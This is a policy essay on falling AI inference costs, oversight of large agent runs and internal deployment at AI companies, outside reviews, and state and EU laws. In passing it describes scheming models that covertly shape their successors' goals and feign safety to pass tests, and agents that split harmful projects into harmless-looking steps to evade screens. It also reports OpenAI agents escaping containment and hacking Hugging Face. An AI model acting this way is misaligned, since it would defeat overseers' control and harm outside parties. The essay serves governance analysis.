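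Estimates of how fast the cost of AI performance is falling differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That calculation tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

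Other researchers use the prices that AI companies post. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the list price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter falls by 71% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used prices from 86 providers and found a fall of only 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

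| What becomes cheaper | Fall per year | Years to close a 650-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold | 2.5 |
| Fixed benchmark performance, earlier estimate | 5- to 10-fold | 2.8 to 4.0 |
| Constant capability at OpenRouter's list prices | 71% | 5.2 |
| Tokens from economy models | 47% | 10.3 |
| Constant capability at 86 providers' list prices | 40% | 12.7 |
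| Tokens from mid-tier models | 36% | 14.5 |

The statistical uncertainty is also large. Zhu's 95% interval for the yearly rate would put the closing time anywhere from 7 to 59 years.

The whole gap has already closed once on a single benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% in January 2025, and that GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question in mid-2026. The price fell about 725-fold in less than 18 months.

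The cheapest-model estimates fit the question best, since a deployer who wants the same result for less can switch to a new model. But long agent tasks may get cheaper more slowly than these estimates imply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere. It also suggests that models below a certain size may never have strong general abilities as agents, which would slow the fall in price.

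Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. But the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level, so they cannot refute the faster estimate. Zhu also found no fall in the price per token from January to July 2026. Prices at constant quality drop mostly when new models arrive, and half of the total change came in two months of 2025. A budget limit may therefore seem stable for half a year and then weaken suddenly.

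The output of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost $6.5 million at list price, or 6,500 times the largest monthly allowance for a Salesforce employee. If the price of such work falls 13-fold each year, one month's allowance would cover it in about 3.4 years, compared with 17 years at Zhu's rate.

Many more firms will be able to afford a dangerous level of effort long before the median deployer can. With a tail exponent of 0.92, each tenfold fall in price multiplies the number of firms above a fixed level of effort by about 8.3. If ten firms can afford it today and prices fall tenfold each year, about 83 can afford it after one year and 690 after two. Suppose again that each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe then rises from 9.6% today to 57% after one year and 99.9% after two. If prices fall by 40% a year instead, about 26 firms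 can afford it after two years, and the chance is 23%. The 1% is illustrative, but this growth in the number of firms means that the time until the median firm catches up overstates how long a high price protects people.

Meanwhile, the biggest spenders keep increasing their use of agents. According to Epoch AI, the list-price value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use has recently doubled about once a month. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as older levels of performance become cheaper. The gap between the biggest spenders and the median may therefore never close. The level of effort that only the biggest spenders can afford today will still become ordinary, but by then they will have reached levels that nobody has tested.

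Access to the models spreads faster than prices fall under most of these estimates. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. An ordinary deployer who wanted to repeat one of today's most expensive hacking runs would probably have a suitable model well before they could afford to run it for long enough.

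## Whether safeguards and laws reach the biggest spenders

Defenders of the budget argument can best answer the objection by pointing out that there are few very big spenders. About 11,900 customers supply nearly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue, and the company knows who they are. An organisation that can spend $6.5 million on one proof can also afford to pay people to watch the agents working on it. If safeguards grew with spending, the largest runs might even be safer than ordinary ones.

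AI companies can monitor most of their customers' agents, because those agents run on computers that the companies control or rent. The exceptions are open-weight models and closed government networks, where the company that made the model may be unable to see how people use it. An AI company's use of its own models is harder to oversee because, although the company has full records of what its agents do, nobody outside it is required to review them.

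### Spending a lot on a few actions

Expensive safeguards are hard to sell, because a company that applies them to everything will lose customers to cheaper rivals. A proposal from July 2026 is to apply them only to the few actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. For those, a deployer might pay several agents to check one another's work, or use a model that people have vetted much more thoroughly. Suppose this multiplies the cost of an action by m, and the chosen actions normally use a share w of all computation. The total bill then rises by

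w × (m − 1)

If m is 100 and w is 0.1%, the increase is 9.9%.

The increase in the total bill depends on the share of computation affected, w, not the share of actions. If the most dangerous 0.1% of actions each use ten times as much computation as an average one, w is about 1% and the bill roughly doubles. Nobody could afford to apply the hundredfold cost to everything the biggest spenders do. On the lognormal curve that fits Ramp's June index, the top 1% of firms account for 57% of spending, so total spending would be about 57 times as high. The idea is more practical inside a single run. Applying the hundredfold cost to the whole output of the Navier–Stokes run would have raised its cost from $6.5 million to $650 million, but applying it to 0.1% of the output would have added only about $640,000.

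To save this money, someone has to pick out the dangerous actions in advance. Suppose ten actions in every million are dangerous, and an automatic screen flags nine of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. The deployer then pays for special treatment of about 110 harmless actions for each dangerous one, which still adds only about 10% to the bill. But the screen misses one dangerous action in ten, so even a perfect safeguard on the flagged actions would remove at most 90% of the danger. The real figure could be much lower if an agent splits a harmful project into steps that look harmless. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police also came from a task nobody would have marked as critical.

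Buyers could do some of the selecting themselves by paying extra for a more reliable agent when a task matters to them. A firm would probably do this for an agent that works on its main database. It has less reason to do so when the harm would fall on other people.

Actions are often easier to pick out by what they can affect. Banks give a few people access to the accounts and make everyone else send a request, rather than trying to predict which employees will steal. A deployer could likewise route every change to a production database, or to an agent's own monitoring, through a few heavily checked agents.

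Reserving expensive safeguards for an agent's most consequential actions works poorly in AI research, where writing training code is both routine and among the most consequential of those actions. If a fifth of an AI company's computation went into such work, a 10% increase in the total bill would pay for safeguards that cost only half as much as the work itself. If such work were rare, the same increase could pay for safeguards that cost many times as much as the work.

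### How AI companies treat their own models

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, that the companies building the most advanced AI systems will use them internally first and may never release some of them. They identified three features of internal use: the safeguards and permissions can differ from those of the public version, some staff and AI systems have privileged access, and companies apply the models to especially valuable work, above all AI research. They acknowledged that there was very little public evidence of how companies managed internal use in practice.

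Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Internal agents may read private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and staff may be able to rewrite the instructions that govern an agent's behavior. Companies allow this because employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers, and because a researcher studying dangerous behavior needs a model that doesn't refuse. But an agent with these permissions can do more damage than a restricted one using the same number of tokens.

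Apollo's main worry about AI research is scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped build its successor could influence the successor's goals. The gains from extra computation can also pass from one model to the next without any scheming. When Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero, two copies of a model played 25,000 games against each other, using a search through possible moves that required a lot of computation. The developers then trained the model to predict the moves the search had favored, and repeated the process with the improved version. An AI company could do something similar with proofs or code from its most expensive runs. The next model would then have some of the same ability at an ordinary price, along with any bad habits nobody had noticed.

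When a company sells a model, customers complain, outside researchers test it and journalists write about its failures. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals. Regulators may not know that an internal model exists.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, asked AI companies about their internal safeguards. OpenAI replied that models at its "Critical" level of ability, or on course to reach it, would need extra protection during development, whether or not it released them. It said it had no such model at the time. Astra later reached that level for hacking. In August, OpenAI decided to confine experiments with Astra to more secure environments, which fits that policy.

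The other answers varied widely. One company had no formal risk requirements for broad internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. One finished its external safety tests only after broad internal use had begun. One said it logs all internal use and keeps the records for at least 30 days. None reported live monitoring that could alter suspicious outputs, though one said only that its approach was rigorous and depended on the case.

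Anthropic, at least, now does more monitoring than these answers suggest. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes automated checks of internal use after the fact, isolated environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some actions. The company also reviews models before using them internally. For the main kinds of misalignment it considers, it rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from its own use, which is harder for outsiders to see.

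These measures are largely voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when the technology changes every few months, but it also lets a company relax a safeguard when a rival is about to reach a result first.

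### What outside reviewers have found

METR has examined several of Anthropic's arguments about its own models. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and did not think Anthropic's report could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

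Larger budgets and models weaken the argument that AI agents are safe because their abilities are limited. Safety will then have to depend more on safeguards, the part of the safety case in which METR's reviewers had the least confidence.

METR had much wider access for two reviews of automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, covering models up to Claude Opus 4.6, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

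The second November review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows the limits of wide access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and tell readers where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning themselves.

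Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its criticisms of Anthropic show that it can still be a useful reviewer.

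### What the laws require for internal use

California enacted *SB 53* in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act became law that December. Illinois has since enacted its own law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws place their main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A bank that buys millions of dollars of agent work from such a developer does not itself count as one, so the laws' provisions on internal use don't apply to the bank's runs.

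Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. The table lists the main rules for models that a developer uses only internally.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
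| Regular information for regulators | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | General description of safety procedures |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Duty to report covers the model's whole life |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and RAISE makes developers register with the state.

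In both states, developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of time or the amount of computation, so it is unclear whether 10,000 agents working for up to 88 hours on a half-trained model would qualify. The quarterly reports are also summaries, so a regulator sees the company's account of a risk but not the data behind it.

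The EU's code comes closest to treating effort as a safety issue. An increase in inference compute can oblige a company to reassess a model and update its report, but the company decides whether the increase is large enough to matter. Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper think many internal models would legally count as on the market once a company builds them into a working system, but this reading is untested.

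In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a contained environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This may be because the law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier and broader bill instead.

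*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions, and the state checks what they claim. If that is the law's purpose, its gaps are less surprising, but the state still has to learn about serious incidents, and Singer and colleagues say California needs to improve incident reporting, among other things.

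The law covers governments' own use even less. The AI Act does not apply to systems that public agencies or private firms use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A company that supplies the Pentagon must still assess its own models, but neither law lets an outside regulator see how much effort a military command puts into a task.

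The state laws may not last in their present form. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of them with federal rules. An earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would ban non-compliant developers from releasing their models, but the ban would not affect a model used only inside the company.

### Thresholds that ignore effort

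The laws use training computation to decide which models to cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the state laws start at 10²⁶. Toby Ord's essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), explains how a deployer can get around such a line by spending more when the model runs. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts a tenfold increase in computation at use as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. If T is the training computation and a deployer multiplies the usual effort by I, the model performs roughly like one trained with

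T × I^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 operations is below both thresholds, but with 10,000 times the usual effort it would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 operations, which is above both. Under the same rule, making up for a tenfold cut in training operations takes about 27 times as much effort, close to MIRI's later estimate of 25.

The rule cannot hold for every task. Ord noted that many methods stopped improving well before such large increases, and AISI found almost no gain on medical questions. The loophole is largest in mathematics, code and hacking, where agents can check their own work.

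The thresholds miss little at the largest AI companies, whose best models exceed them. The greater problem is that a covered model is treated the same whether someone spends a dollar or several million running it. A rich buyer could also spend heavily on running a smaller model that the rules don't cover, perhaps an open-weight one.

One fix would be a lower threshold for models whose training helps them benefit from long runs. Ord considered this but expected it to complicate the rules and make the boundaries less clear. Training thresholds identify models that might be dangerous, while a rule about effort would have to cover what people do with those models, which is harder for regulators to observe.

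### Whether to delay public release

Most safety tests and reports are due before a public release, so they can delay that release while internal use continues. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such delays may increase the danger. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had not released it to the public four months later. During a delay like this, the model's heaviest users are the company's own staff, who may have no spending caps.

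The essay's central claim is that the critical moment comes before release. If a misaligned model takes over most of a company's AI research, it can shape the goals of its successor. By the time the successor is ready for customers, it may be good enough at appearing safe to pass the tests, or useful enough that the company releases it anyway. A long delay before release also keeps the public and most governments from knowing what the best models can do, and leaves those models in the hands of a few people.

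The essay sets out several good arguments for delaying public release. Release gives criminals access to tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a delay gives defenders time to prepare. Release also lets rival companies copy a model's abilities or use the model to speed up their own research. A habit of delaying releases might make it easier to delay internal use later.

The balance depends on how many deployers a release adds and how dangerous each one is. If a release gives 1,000 well-funded deployers access to a model, and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, together they add a risk of about 1%. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, they add about 9.5%. A company whose internal use carried a 3% risk would be more dangerous than the deployers at 1%, but less dangerous than them at 9.5%. The essay is more convincing about misalignment in AI research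 than about misuse, because the number of people with access matters a lot for misuse.

It recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Doing both would limit the company's own effort on a new model as well as its customers'.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to make deployers report very large runs. A threshold of $1 million at list price would have covered the Navier–Stokes run, but only if it applied to the combined usage of all agents working on the same goal, since each agent used only about $650 of output. AI companies could file the reports for their customers and for themselves. But if prices fell 13-fold a year, the fastest estimated rate, the same output would cost $500,000 after one year and no longer require a report, so regulators would have to revise the threshold often. Many reports would also concern trivial work,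 as the token rankings at Meta and Amazon suggest, and any filed after a run would come too late to stop it.

Developers could also test models at the budgets people will use. AISI's search for a minimum informative budget would help keep these tests affordable, but a company planning a record run cannot learn everything from smaller tests. A full-scale rehearsal would double the cost and would itself be a very large run that needed isolation. Pausing at each tenfold increase in spending to check the agents' conduct is cheaper. Going from $650 to $6.5 million takes four steps, and each review would cost little compared with the money already spent. The reviewers would still need authority to stop a run that was close to success.

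Outside review of internal use would cover the months before a model goes on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a four-week pilot of such a review, covering agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Kwon and Casper point to a stricter precedent in the nuclear industry, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

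California legislators want to make embedded review compulsory. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that independent auditors would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) explains that the bill, AB 1, would also lower SB 53's training threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Legislators introduced it on December 7, 2026, so it may change a lot before any vote. A legal right of access would address Gyges's point about authority, but the evaluators would still need enough staff to follow thousands of agents.

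A second bill from the same day, SB 27, would regulate research effort directly. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of computation that a company may use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and impose a delay before a new model could work on AI research. The delay would narrow the gap between internal and public models by holding back internal use. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27, and one OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 has doubts about limits based on a share of computation. Such a limit also lets a company that doubles its supply of chips double its research effort without exceeding its share.

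Embedded evaluators suit AI companies because there are few of them and they hold the newest models. Reports from the seller are more practical for rich firms, because nobody could station evaluators at 11,900 customers. Neither would work on a classified network, where a government would have to appoint inspectors with security clearance and give them the power to stop its own runs.
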